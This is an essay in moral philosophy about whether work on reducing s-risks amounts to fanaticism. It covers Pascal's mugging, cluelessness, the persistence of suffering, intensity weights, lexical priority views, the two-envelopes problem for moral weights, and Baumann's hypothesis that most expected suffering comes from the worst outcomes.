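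Greaves and MacAskill think the worry about fanaticism has little force for a whole society, but they are less sure about individuals. They find hardly any ordinary decisions that rest on a chance of one in ten billion. Their closest example is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seatbelts for that reason. They trust their judgement about what society should do more than their intuitions about tiny probabilities, so they tentatively conclude that the objection fails. Even so, they count it among the weakest points in their case. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also suggest that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals.

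One argument for judging efforts together uses the same one-mile drive. A driver who ignores any risk below one in a million and considers each mile separately will never buckle up, even though the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* concludes that we should judge repeated actions as a whole, and extends this to donations that form part of a larger effort.

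A reader of the essay showed that the problem can also arise between people. Suppose all 8 billion people on Earth must each choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of an agonizing experience. If everyone ignores risks that small, about 8,000 people will end up in agony. Everyone may agree that 8 billion inconveniences would have been better, even though each person followed their own rule.

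Another reader replied that drivers control their own future trips, whereas a donor has almost no control over what the rest of humanity does about catastrophic risks. The other 9,999 donors will decide whether to give regardless of what that donor does. It is also unclear who belongs to the group, and whether it should include the people creating the risk. The essay's author suggests counting everyone who takes the same action, but admits that this needs more work.

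Although the boundaries of the group are vague, pooling its members' chances does not make every gamble reasonable. If all 8 billion people paid the mugger in option C, and each payment added 10⁻³⁰ to the chance of success, the combined chance would still be less than 10⁻²⁰. In option B, the combined chance reaches one in 10,000 with a group that could fit in a small stadium.

Pooling does less for B than it does for seatbelts, however. Over billions of journeys, seatbelts are certain to save many lives. Work against s-risks can't become a sure thing in this way, because there is only one future. Even if donors removed the whole 1%, there would be a 99% chance that no s-risk was coming anyway. (Whether a donor should mind this is a question about aversion to making no difference.)

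### A mugging without magic

If it is reasonable to act on small but realistic probabilities, a mugger may be able to exploit that. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes how. The mugger claims that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing the only vaccine that will work, and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on until it finishes. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real, so the probability that the whole story is true is one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵.

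The mugger then points out that Earth could support a billion people at a time for the next billion years, or about ten quadrillion lives in total. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early for some other reason, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with malaria nets costs about $4,000, so the pint still does over a hundred times as much good per dollar as the nets.

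Pascal's problem gets worse after he pays the mugger. The mugger points out that one route to the shops passes a diplomatic building, where Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the shop on the other route uses bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. The mugger replies that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even the smallest difference outweighs the price of the groceries. An expected-value maximizer must therefore consider the risk of extinction before every errand.

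Option B's difference probability is ten million times larger than the one for the pint, but a critic can say that both cases multiply some guesses together and then multiply the result by the size of an enormous future. The answer to this objection depends on whether the guesses favour one choice over the other, how much we should trust them, and whether the future at stake is really so enormous.

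### When an effort could backfire

Hiller and Hasan (2023) proposed the "many muggers" reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. It treats a vast reward for refusing to pay the mugger as just as likely as one for paying. They add that a person with unlimited powers would hardly need someone's wallet, so the demand is evidence that the mugger has no such powers.

On this view, we may ignore the mugger's offer because opposing possibilities cancel it out, whatever its probability. But a car journey's emissions are more likely to make the world worse than better, so a small expected harm remains, and the driver should take it into account. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of the everyday risks in Balfour's dialogue do cancel, so they reject its conclusion.

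Is work on s-risks more like the journey or the mugger's offer? Suppose an effort has a probability h of reducing the risk and otherwise increases it by the same amount. Its expected effect is then 2h − 1 times what it would be if it were sure to help. If h is 51%, this factor is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and Option B prevents 2 × 10¹⁰ units in expectation instead of 10¹².

That is still 20,000 times as much as option A. The two options break even only when h falls to 50.00005%. But if h is 49%, B causes 2 × 10¹⁰ units of suffering in expectation, which is worse than not donating at all, and hardly anyone can tell 51% from 49% when the outcome lies centuries away.

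Such work can backfire. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They would probably have overlooked science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Even a successful project can have a bad side effect. Pettigrew observes in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that preventing extinction makes both long happy futures and long miserable ones more likely. If the chance of extinction falls from 10% to 9%, and 1% of the futures in which humanity survives contain an s-risk, the chance of an s-risk rises from 0.90% to 0.91%. This increase of 10⁻⁴ would cancel the effect of 10,000 donations to option B.

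Philosophers use the term cluelessness for the general problem that we may have no idea whether an action will do more good or harm in the long run. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to insist that research on AI safety is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer. For s-risks, DiGiovanni's reply relies on persistent states, which are conditions that would last for a very long time once the world entered them. If some technology or government could soon lock in the conditions for enormous suffering, we need only predict how our actions affect the next few decades, because those conditions would then persist. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which of these states are more prone to s-risks.

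DiGiovanni thinks that targeted work, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, may have fewer unintended effects than broad attempts to change society, which influence many things at once. Broad work can help in a wider range of futures, though, and some of it aims only to leave later generations better prepared, since they will know more about the dangers. If a donor cannot say why a project is more likely to help than to harm, they have no better reason to fund it than to give money to Pascal's mugger.

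### Correcting a speculative estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has proposed a way to handle estimates that rest on little evidence. We start with a prior, meaning what we would expect of a project before seeing the estimate. We combine the prior with the estimate using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior.

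Suppose the value of projects follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new project is worth 100, with a standard error of 10. The adjusted value is

100 × 1² / (1² + 10²) = 100/101 ≈ 1.

Taken at face value, the estimate was a hundred times too high. Larger estimates end up even lower after adjustment if their errors grow in proportion. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is adjusted down to 5, while an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 is adjusted down to 0.1. This adjustment is a good defence against muggers, because someone who promises more without giving better evidence becomes less persuasive.

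However, this result depends heavily on the bell curve. On that curve, a project that is really worth 100 lies a hundred standard deviations from the mean, which makes it practically impossible. The value of real projects can differ by large factors, so it may be fairer to put the bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. Suppose a typical project does a hundredth as much good as option A, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. The estimate for B is a million times the value of A. If the standard error of that estimate is a factor of 100, the adjusted expected value of B is about three times that of A. If it is a factor of 1,000, B is worth about 0.7 times as much as A, and the donor should choose A.

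So B's lead can disappear even if we accept that some projects are vastly better than others. A defender of B can dispute the prior, since we may learn little from ordinary charities about projects that aim to affect the whole future. But without such a prior, it is harder to explain why we should distrust the mugger's numbers and not B's. Correcting twice would also be a mistake. If the donor settled on 1% and one part in a million only after allowing for weak evidence, those figures already include part of the correction.

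### How long would the suffering last?

The number of units at stake is also an estimate, and much of it may come from assuming that things will stay the same for millions of years. Thorstad (2023) criticises this assumption in calculations about human extinction in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom, for example, imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would then seem to save 10⁸ lives.

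But humanity has to survive every one of those ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, r can be at most about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20%. Even a seemingly small reduction in total risk would require nearly every future century to be extraordinarily safe, and people alive today have little control over that.

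Thorstad's corrections can be very large. A population that adds ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries produces 10¹⁴ lives. If each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected number falls to about 4 × 10¹⁰, 2,500 times fewer. One estimate of the cost of saving a year of life by preventing pandemics was $18 to $50. When Thorstad included a 20% risk of extinction per century and assumed that the spending would make only the present century safer, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

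Thorstad models only extinction, so these figures do not carry over directly to s-risks, but a donor can ask the same question about option B. Suppose the catastrophe is a trillion beings in constant severe suffering. That is 10¹⁴ units per century, so reaching the full 10²⁰ units would take a million centuries. But the suffering might end sooner, perhaps because the regime collapses, its victims are freed or the civilization dies out. If the chance of it ending is 1% in each century, the expected duration is only 100 centuries. The last column of the table also allows for the possibility that B backfires.

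| Chance per century that the suffering ends | Expected duration in centuries | Expected units at stake | B compared with A | The same, with a 51% chance of helping and 49% of equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None before the millionth century | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ | 1,000,000 times | 20,000 times |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 times | 200 times |
| 1% | 100 | 10¹⁶ | 100 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 times | 0.1 times |

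This calculation should include only the risk that humanity dies out after the catastrophe has begun. The chance that humanity dies out earlier already lowers the outcome probability, so counting that chance again would bias the calculation against B.

An s-risk might well last longer than the lower rows suggest. If the suffering is spread over many planets, no single revolt or disaster is likely to end all of it. Thorstad also argues that falling birth rates could leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born, but this argument hardly applies to digital minds. Thorstad notes that digital populations designed to expand could come much closer than humans to filling the available space.

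Still, supporters of B need an argument for persistence and can't simply assume a million centuries in the formula. DiGiovanni's reply to cluelessness depends on the same argument, since we can ignore the later centuries only if the world stays in whatever state it enters. If persistent states are rare, the suffering would be shorter and the effects of today's work would be harder to predict. In the bottom right cell of the table, A does ten times as much good as B, so the donor can prefer A without objecting to acting on small probabilities.

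## How much weight to give the intensity of suffering

The comparison between options A and B has so far treated every person-year of severe suffering alike. But suffering in the worst futures might be far more intense than the suffering caused by the disease that A relieves. The intensity weight, w, is the number of person-years of ordinary severe suffering that are as bad as one person-year of extreme suffering.

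The weight affects how small a probability the donor can act on. Suppose A surely prevents b units of ordinary severe suffering, while B has a probability q of preventing M units of extreme suffering. B has the higher expected value when q × w × M is greater than b, so the two options break even at

q = b / (w × M).

In the running example, b is 10⁶ and M is 10²⁰, so the break-even difference probability is 10⁻¹⁴ at a weight of 1 and 10⁻²⁰ at a weight of a million. A donor who uses the heavier weight would still choose B even if the real probability were a billion times smaller than the stipulated 10⁻⁸.

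A heavy weight can also make B do more good than A when it otherwise would not. If the catastrophe would last only about five centuries and B is nearly as likely to backfire as to help, A does ten times as much good as B at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10 they do equal good, and at 1,000 B does 100 times as much good as A.

Running the calculation again at a weight of 1 shows whether the case for B depends on the weight. With the original figures it doesn't, because B still leads by a factor of a million. With the short catastrophe, B leads only if the weight is above 10, and the donor has to defend a weight that high. Such a weight is not yet fanatical, since many people would accept ten days of bad toothache to avoid one day of torture. But the larger the weight, the smaller the probabilities the donor must be willing to act on.

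Applying the weight w cannot break the tie between B and the mugging in option C. The mugger can also promise to prevent extreme suffering, so the values of both options are multiplied by w and remain equal.

People can also easily apply the weight too broadly. Lukas Gloor, a researcher on s-risks, imagines a catastrophe in which 90% of the victims suffer at medium intensity and 10% at strong or unbearable intensity. If only that 10% gets a weight of a million, the average weight across all victims is about 100,000. And if someone has already counted a year of torture as many units of suffering because of its intensity, weighting it again counts the intensity twice.

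### When the weight cancels

Suppose the donor's sure option also relieves extreme suffering, for example by treating cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known. Its value then also rises with w, so B is better when q × w × 10²⁰ is greater than w × 10⁶, and w cancels.

| Intensity weight | Break-even probability if A relieves ordinary severe suffering | Break-even probability if A relieves extreme suffering |
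|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| No limit | 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

A heavy weight can even count against work on s-risks. If a tenth of the suffering in B is extreme but half of the suffering in A is, weighting extreme suffering a million times more heavily cuts B's lead from 1,000,000 to about 200,000. Intensity weights therefore help B mainly against options that prevent milder harm or promote happiness, and do little to help it against the best ways of relieving agony today.

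### Lexical views and tiny risks

The bottom row of the table describes a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness or lesser harm can outweigh suffering above some intensity. The name comes from how dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

Bergman defends such a view in *Utilitarians should accept that some suffering cannot be “offset”*. He asks readers to imagine living through every life in a possible world, and then to consider whether they would accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture followed by any amount of happiness. Bergman would refuse, and he thinks a perfectly rational version of himself would too.

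This view conflicts with continuity, an axiom of standard decision theory. Continuity implies that, given a good world, a mediocre one and a terrible one, some gamble between the good and the terrible is exactly as good as getting the mediocre one for certain. Bergman denies this when the terrible world contains catastrophic suffering. He points out that someone who refuses every such gamble can still have consistent preferences, which nobody can exploit through a series of trades.

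Lexical views remain fanatical even when they are consistent. As fanaticism is usually defined, a tiny probability outweighs a sure thing only if the stake is enormous, but on a lexical view the stake can be a single victim. A commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a 2026 essay, asks whether we should accept ten years of annoying pain to avoid a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. If excruciating pain has lexical priority whatever its probability and duration, we should. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a blog essay, calls this kind of vulnerability "philosophical mugging".

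Critics also object to the sharp boundary between pain that happiness can outweigh and pain that it cannot. At some point, heating a fire by a fraction of a degree would push the pain of touching it across that boundary. The pain would feel almost the same as before, yet no amount of extra happiness could make up for the change. Replying to an objection of this kind, Bergman conceded that it had moved him some way towards thinking his view was wrong.

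How probable must extreme suffering be before it takes priority? Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a similar question about absolute moral rules. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a rescuer can stop it only by shooting the skier. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier means to kill?

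Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view on which some considerations absolutely outrank others, and finds a problem with every probability threshold for applying that priority. If it applies at any probability above zero, the view is absurdly demanding, because almost any action might have almost any result. Requiring certainty would mean the view almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain.

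If the probability has to pass some threshold, the view gives contradictory advice. Huemer imagines a donor who thinks that one masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for poor people whose lives are barely worth living. The donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, so if the donor considers each gift separately, the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so if the donor considers the gifts together, both artists should get the money.

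With a threshold of one in a million, the 10,000 donors to option B would face the same contradiction. Each donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe is below the threshold, so each should choose A if it prevents enough milder suffering. But their combined chance is above the threshold, so together they should choose B no matter how much milder suffering A prevents.

Huemer recommends giving up the infinite weight. If a harm that is sure to happen gives us a reason of finite weight W to prevent it, a probability p of that harm gives us a reason of weight p × W. Someone can make W very large and still avoid the paradox. W then serves as the intensity weight in the break-even formula.

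### Can a lexical view handle risk?

Defenders of lexical views can reply that we should minimize the expected amount of extreme suffering, and consider milder suffering only to break ties. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why this works better than calling the graver harm infinitely bad. A doctor must choose between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another a 1% chance, and the third a minute chance. If death is infinitely bad, so is any chance of death, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest medicine. If the doctor instead minimizes the expected number of deaths, they will choose the safest one.

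The same rule forbids driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, and no number of headaches can outweigh that chance. Smith therefore considers ignoring risks below some threshold, but this approach faces a version of Huemer's problem. Suppose the threshold is one in five million, and ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned. If we list the ten poisonings separately, each has a probability of one in ten million, so we ignore them all. If we count them as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, so we must take it seriously. Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, regardless of its probability.

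Vinding (2022) argues in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* that lexical views are less extreme in practice than in theory, because we can seldom be sure that a particular instance of suffering is mild. A person who wakes up in agony under anaesthesia may look unconscious, and we know even less about what fish or insects feel.

Vinding's example is a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger beings, each with a 51% chance. If we rounded each probability to 0% or 100%, we would help the larger beings. In expectation, though, 100 million of the small beings can suffer extremely, compared with 510,000 of the larger ones. If the two kinds suffer equally often, helping the small beings prevents almost 200 times as much extreme suffering.

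Suppose 1% of the suffering that A relieves is extreme. A is then certain to prevent 10⁴ units of extreme suffering, so even on a lexical view, B's break-even probability is 10⁴ / 10²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero. The donor can turn down gambles with a lower probability, provided the stake is no larger than B's.

Vinding's point makes the conflict with common sense rarer but does not eliminate it. If two options differ by a 10⁻³⁰ chance that one more person is tortured, someone who holds the lexical view must choose the safer option, even if it gives a billion people a headache.

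Two weaker views limit such sacrifices. On the first, Vinding explains, suffering gets so much worse as it intensifies that one instance of the most extreme kind is at least as bad as all the mild suffering that could physically exist. The weight on extreme suffering is enormous but finite. Suppose the universe has room for 10⁴⁰ units of mild suffering, and one unit of extreme suffering is as bad as all of them. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of that extreme unit is then as bad as 10¹⁰ units of mild suffering for certain. A billion headaches, at one unit each, would not outweigh it, but more than 10¹⁰ would. When the alternative is mild suffering, this view would still favour B at probabilities far below the 10⁻³⁰ in the mugging.

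Vinding calls the other view "lexicality in expectation". It holds that we should expect so much extreme suffering in the future that no physically possible amount of mild suffering would be worse. This view combines a forecast with a finite weight, so it depends on the estimates of probability, scale and duration. Someone who doubts those estimates therefore can't use it to defend the case for B.

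### A million times worse?

An online discussion of Daniel's talk on s-risks in 2017 centred on intensity weights. One reader argued that people should focus on s-risks because an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than human extinction without being a million times less likely. The reader said they had previously assumed that s-risks could wait because they were less likely than extinction, which does not follow if s-risks are also much worse.

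The reader pictured possible futures shaped by powerful AI as a landscape. Extinction is a flat plain, a flourishing future is a tall, narrow peak, and a pit astronomically deeper than the peak is high surrounds the peak. If we are more likely to fall into the pit than to reach the peak, we should prefer to stay on the plain.

Christiano agreed that anyone who accepted the million-to-one ratio should be mainly concerned with s-risks. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways to prevent them were perhaps ten times less effective. By these guesses, work on s-risks would come first if they were more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction, and a ratio of a million is far above that.

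Christiano rejected the ratio. Another reader complained that the argument sounded like a recipe for Pascal's mugging, and the first reader replied that this would be true only if one-in-a-million events were as rare as meeting God. Christiano also used the word "fanatical", but he applied it to the moral view behind the ratio. He thought that people who took their moral uncertainty seriously would tend to move away from that view.

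Christiano's objection concerned how to average over that uncertainty. He said that the relevant figure is the expected badness of an s-risk divided by the expected badness of extinction, which can be far smaller than the average ratio between the two harms. If there is a 50% chance that s-risks are two million times worse than extinction, the average ratio is at least a million, but s-risks may still be much less than a million times worse in expectation.

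### Which unit stays fixed

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a unit of suffering matters 1,000 times as much as a unit of happiness, and a 50% chance that they matter equally. We can calculate the average in two ways.

| What we hold fixed | Value if suffering matters 1,000 times as much | Value if they matter equally | Average | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness counts as 1 | Suffering: 1,000 | Suffering: 1 | Suffering: 500.5 | About 500 to 1 |
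| Suffering counts as 1 | Happiness: 0.001 | Happiness: 1 | Happiness: 0.5005 | About 2 to 1 |

Both rows use the same probabilities and the same two moral views. When happiness is the fixed unit, far more seems to be at stake if suffering matters 1,000 times as much as happiness, so that view dominates the average. When suffering is the fixed unit, more is at stake if happiness and suffering matter equally.

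Brian Tomasik, whose work Christiano cited, applies this to a single life in his Reducing Suffering essay *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. Jim has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian counts +10 for Jim's happiness and −1 for his suffering. A utilitarian who gives suffering more weight thinks Jim's suffering exceeded his happiness tenfold, which we can write as +10 and −100. If we give the two views equal probability, Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5. But we can write the second view equally well as +0.1 and −1, which makes the expected value +4.05.

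Tomasik compares this to the two-envelopes paradox, in which a faulty calculation always favors swapping the envelope you hold for the other one. There is a correct average when we are uncertain about facts but have a single scale of value. If a brain scan could show that a digital mind feels either 1 or 1,000 units of pain on that scale, the average is 500.5. But when we are uncertain about the scale itself, no fact determines how to convert one moral view's units into another's. Tomasik would rather treat the views as factions in a parliament that bargain and share out the money.

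St. Jules (2024) is more optimistic in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. St. Jules argues that we should hold the value of human experience fixed when we compare humans with other animals, because we know that suffering is bad from our own experience. On this view, what a chicken feels is a question of fact. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, another 2024 essay, also argues that Tomasik's worry rules out only some ways of averaging.

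However, the problem returns for intensity weights. St. Jules admits he is uncertain how bad different pains are relative to each other, even pains he has felt himself. If two pains are both human experiences, fixing human experience as the reference point does not determine which pain to use as the unit.

Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that the intensity weight is a million and a 50% chance that it is 1. The average weight is about 500,000 if ordinary severe suffering is the unit, but about 2 if extreme suffering is the unit. In the original example, B wins with either unit. With the short catastrophe, where B does a tenth as much good as A at a weight of 1, B leads by a factor of 50,000 with the first unit and trails by a factor of five with the second. In Tomasik's parliament, one faction would then fund B and the other A.

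Holding the milder unit fixed also allows an unlikely moral view to dominate the average. A view with only a 1% chance of being right can do so by giving intense suffering a weight of a billion, and a lexical view does so at any probability above zero. Pascal's mugger wins in the same way, by naming a number large enough to outweigh the low probability that he is telling the truth. A case for prioritizing s-risks that succeeds only under this method of averaging can therefore be called fanatical even if the catastrophe itself is quite likely.

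### Vast happiness has a tail too

If a small chance of preventing vast suffering outweighs a sure good, so should a small chance of creating vast happiness. Suppose option D costs the same and adds 10⁻⁸ to the probability of a future containing 10²⁰ person-years of bliss. If a year of bliss is as good as a year of severe suffering is bad, D is worth 10¹² units, the same as B. The donor can prefer B to A at a weight of 1, but needs a further reason to prefer B to D.

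The charge of fanaticism gives no reason to choose one option over the other, because both have the same probability of making a difference. The dispute is over how much suffering matters compared with happiness and how likely each kind of future is.

Most people would refuse a day of the worst torture in exchange for a day of the greatest pleasure they know. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2017 discussion, suggested that this reflects human biology. Animals never try to maximize their own pain, so there was no evolutionary pressure to make intense pain hard to reach. There was pressure to prevent them from triggering pleasure at will, which is why food becomes less enjoyable when we are full. Shulman thought engineers with fine control over a nervous system could create pleasures that people would trade second for second against the worst pains.

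In an earlier blog post, Shulman argued that a given amount of energy could produce equal amounts of pleasure or pain. Knutsson (2017) grants that future beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than any human, but questions the claim about energy. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* goes further and asks whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. If we seek pleasure mainly to satisfy needs and desires, pleasure may peak at perfect contentment, which would be less intense than the worst suffering.

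Both sides can try to explain away the other's intuitions. People who give suffering special weight say that evolution made us cling to life whether or not it is worth living. Christiano replied that our horror of intense suffering also comes from evolution, so it is no better a guide to what matters. If he is right, biology gives little support to either a weight of a million or a weight of 1.

Another reply is that treating happiness and suffering alike also has a terrible implication. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, a world of blissful people who never suffer is worse than one in which a vast population lives in pure misery, as long as enough other people in the second world have lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and DiGiovanni considers it a strong reason to adopt a suffering-focused view.

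Any finite weight on the intensity of suffering lets enough mild happiness outweigh mass torture. As DiGiovanni notes, if suffering counts X times as much as happiness, we need only add X times as many barely happy people. A lexical view, which gives torture infinite weight, prevents this, but a donor who holds it must face Huemer's problem about risk, because even the remotest chance of torture then overrides all milder concerns. The choice between these views may be the hardest in the debate over weights.

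Probabilities might break the tie between B and D. Some participants in the 2017 discussion argued that a very good future needs many things to go right at once, while a single failure can produce a very bad one. Gloor has guessed that a future with nearly as much happiness as possible is about 40 times less likely than one in which humanity or its successors settle space with much less happiness. But he thinks that the worst outcomes are very rare, and that those who weigh happiness and suffering equally should probably worry more about extinction. More people will try to create good futures than bad ones, so extreme happiness is more likely than extreme suffering to result from deliberate effort.

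### Priority without heavy weights

The donor can also rank B above D at a weight of 1 by denying that we have a reason to create happy people. Many philosophers find it plausible that we should avoid creating a child whose life would be miserable, but that we have no duty to create one just because the child would be happy. This pair of claims is called the Asymmetry.

On such a view, the bliss in option D gives the donor no reason to fund it, because the people who would enjoy it do not yet exist. B keeps its full 10¹² units, since the victims of an s-risk would exist and suffer. B's break-even probability against A is still 10⁻¹⁴.

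D might have another benefit if it worked by preventing extinction. If extinction would take 40 good years from each of the 8 billion people alive today, and a good year counts as one unit, the loss would be 3.2 × 10¹¹ units. A 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing that loss is worth 3,200 units, less than either A or B.

Gloor lists other views that can lead to the same priority, including prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. None of these views requires believing that an hour of agony is a million times as bad as an hour of ordinary severe pain.

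The Asymmetry has problems too. It is hard to explain why a possible person's misery counts against creating them if their happiness counts for nothing, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that some versions produce inconsistent rankings. If happy years count for nothing, a civilization with 9,999 happy years for every year of severe suffering would also be worse than an empty universe.

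## How to check whether the rarest outcomes carry the argument

The 10²⁰ units at stake in option B may be an average over catastrophes of very different sizes. If one catastrophe in a million accounts for nearly all of that average, the 1% outcome probability is misleading, because the donor is paying mainly to reduce a far smaller risk.

### Baumann's hypothesis

The case for focusing on worst-case outcomes depends on how unevenly suffering is spread over possible futures. Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* examines this question. His extreme outcome dominance hypothesis is that most expected future suffering comes from a small share of outcomes, the worst ones. To test it, we would rank all possible futures by how much suffering they contain, take the worst futures that together make up 1%, 5% or 10% of the probability, and calculate their share of total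 expected suffering. The cutoff is arbitrary, so the hypothesis could be that the worst 1% contribute more than half, or that the worst 5% contribute more than 80%.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, summarizes the whole distribution in one number. If s(a) is the share of expected suffering in the worst fraction a of futures, then

G = 2 × ∫₀¹ s(a) da − 1.

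G is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if almost all of it lies in very few futures. Baumann suggests that the hypothesis is true if G is at least about 0.75. For comparison, estimates of G for global income range from 0.61 to 0.68.

The result also depends on what we count as one future. Nobody knows how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation, and these unknowns could make suffering vary hugely between futures in ways that don't help anyone decide what to work on. Baumann therefore prefers to compare states of the world at a particular point, such as when civilization has settled into a stable condition. A state includes things like which values are dominant and how well the main actors cooperate, and its score is the suffering we would expect to follow from it.

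This averaging can hide tiny probabilities. A world state might have an average of 10²⁰ units of suffering only because there is a 10⁻¹⁵ chance that the universe has room for 10³⁵. So the donor should also check which possibilities within each state account for its expected suffering.

Baumann prefers to model suffering with a lognormal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. The amount of suffering might be such a product, of factors such as the degree of conflict and the distribution of values. In this model, the logarithm of suffering follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function, used to calculate areas under a bell curve. The coefficient is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2.

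The other main candidate is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which the chance of exceeding severity x is proportional to x⁻ᵅ. For α above 1, the Gini coefficient is 1/(2α − 1), so it is 0.5 when α is 1.5 and approaches 1 as α falls towards 1. Distributions this unequal exist, but Baumann does not think they are especially common. Extremes don't dominate an ordinary bell curve, and the exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of only 0.5.

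### Wars, disasters and crime

Baumann looks at other bad things to get a first idea of what to expect, and the clearest support comes from war. One study he cites, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. It reports a tail so heavy that the average number of casualties at first appears infinite. The true average must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than exist.

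Natural disasters often follow heavy-tailed distributions too, and it makes sense to prepare mainly for severe ones, but hardly anyone plans for an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes. Even among today's sources of suffering, Baumann doubts that one dominates. People often call factory farming by far the largest, but industrial fishing and insect farming might rival it.

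Suffering could be distributed more unequally across possible futures than in these examples. Most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. But war casualties also span many orders of magnitude, and Baumann isn't sure that the expected suffering of different world states spans more than about six orders of magnitude. Researchers have described specific ways extreme suffering could arise, such as threats between powerful agents, but he considers it very unlikely that anyone will carry out such threats on a large scale. He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

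We can't determine from history how heavy the tail is. A chapter on violent conflict in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that the average of past casualties severely underestimates the true average, because the largest wars are rare and the gaps between them are long. For s-risks, we have no past cases to average.

### The worst hundredth and the worst millionth

A Gini coefficient near 1 doesn't show whether an argument is fanatical. For that, we need to know how far into the tail most of the expected suffering lies. In a lognormal distribution, the worst fraction a of outcomes holds the share

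Φ(σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point that only a fraction a of the curve exceeds. The formula works because weighting each outcome by its suffering moves the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. For the worst 1%, z is 2.33. If σ is 2, the share is Φ(2 − 2.33) = Φ(−0.33), or about 37%. For the worst millionth, z is 4.75.

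| σ | One standard deviation multiplies suffering by | Gini coefficient | Share in the worst 1% | Share in the worst millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.52 | 9% | less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.84 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.97 | 75% | 4% |
| 5 | 148 | above 0.99 | 99.6% | 60% |

An argument can depend mainly on the worst 1% of outcomes without being fanatical. A 1% chance is about the same as the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, and planning mainly around risks of that size is prudent. When σ is 3, the worst 1% of outcomes account for three quarters of the suffering, but removing the worst millionth would reduce the total by only 4%.

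The argument would be fanatical if most of the reason to act came from the worst millionth of s-risks, because that reason would disappear once we left out the tiniest probabilities. If an s-risk has a 1% chance, one from the worst millionth has a chance of 10⁻⁸, and option B lowers that by one part in a million. The donor would mostly be paying for a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference.

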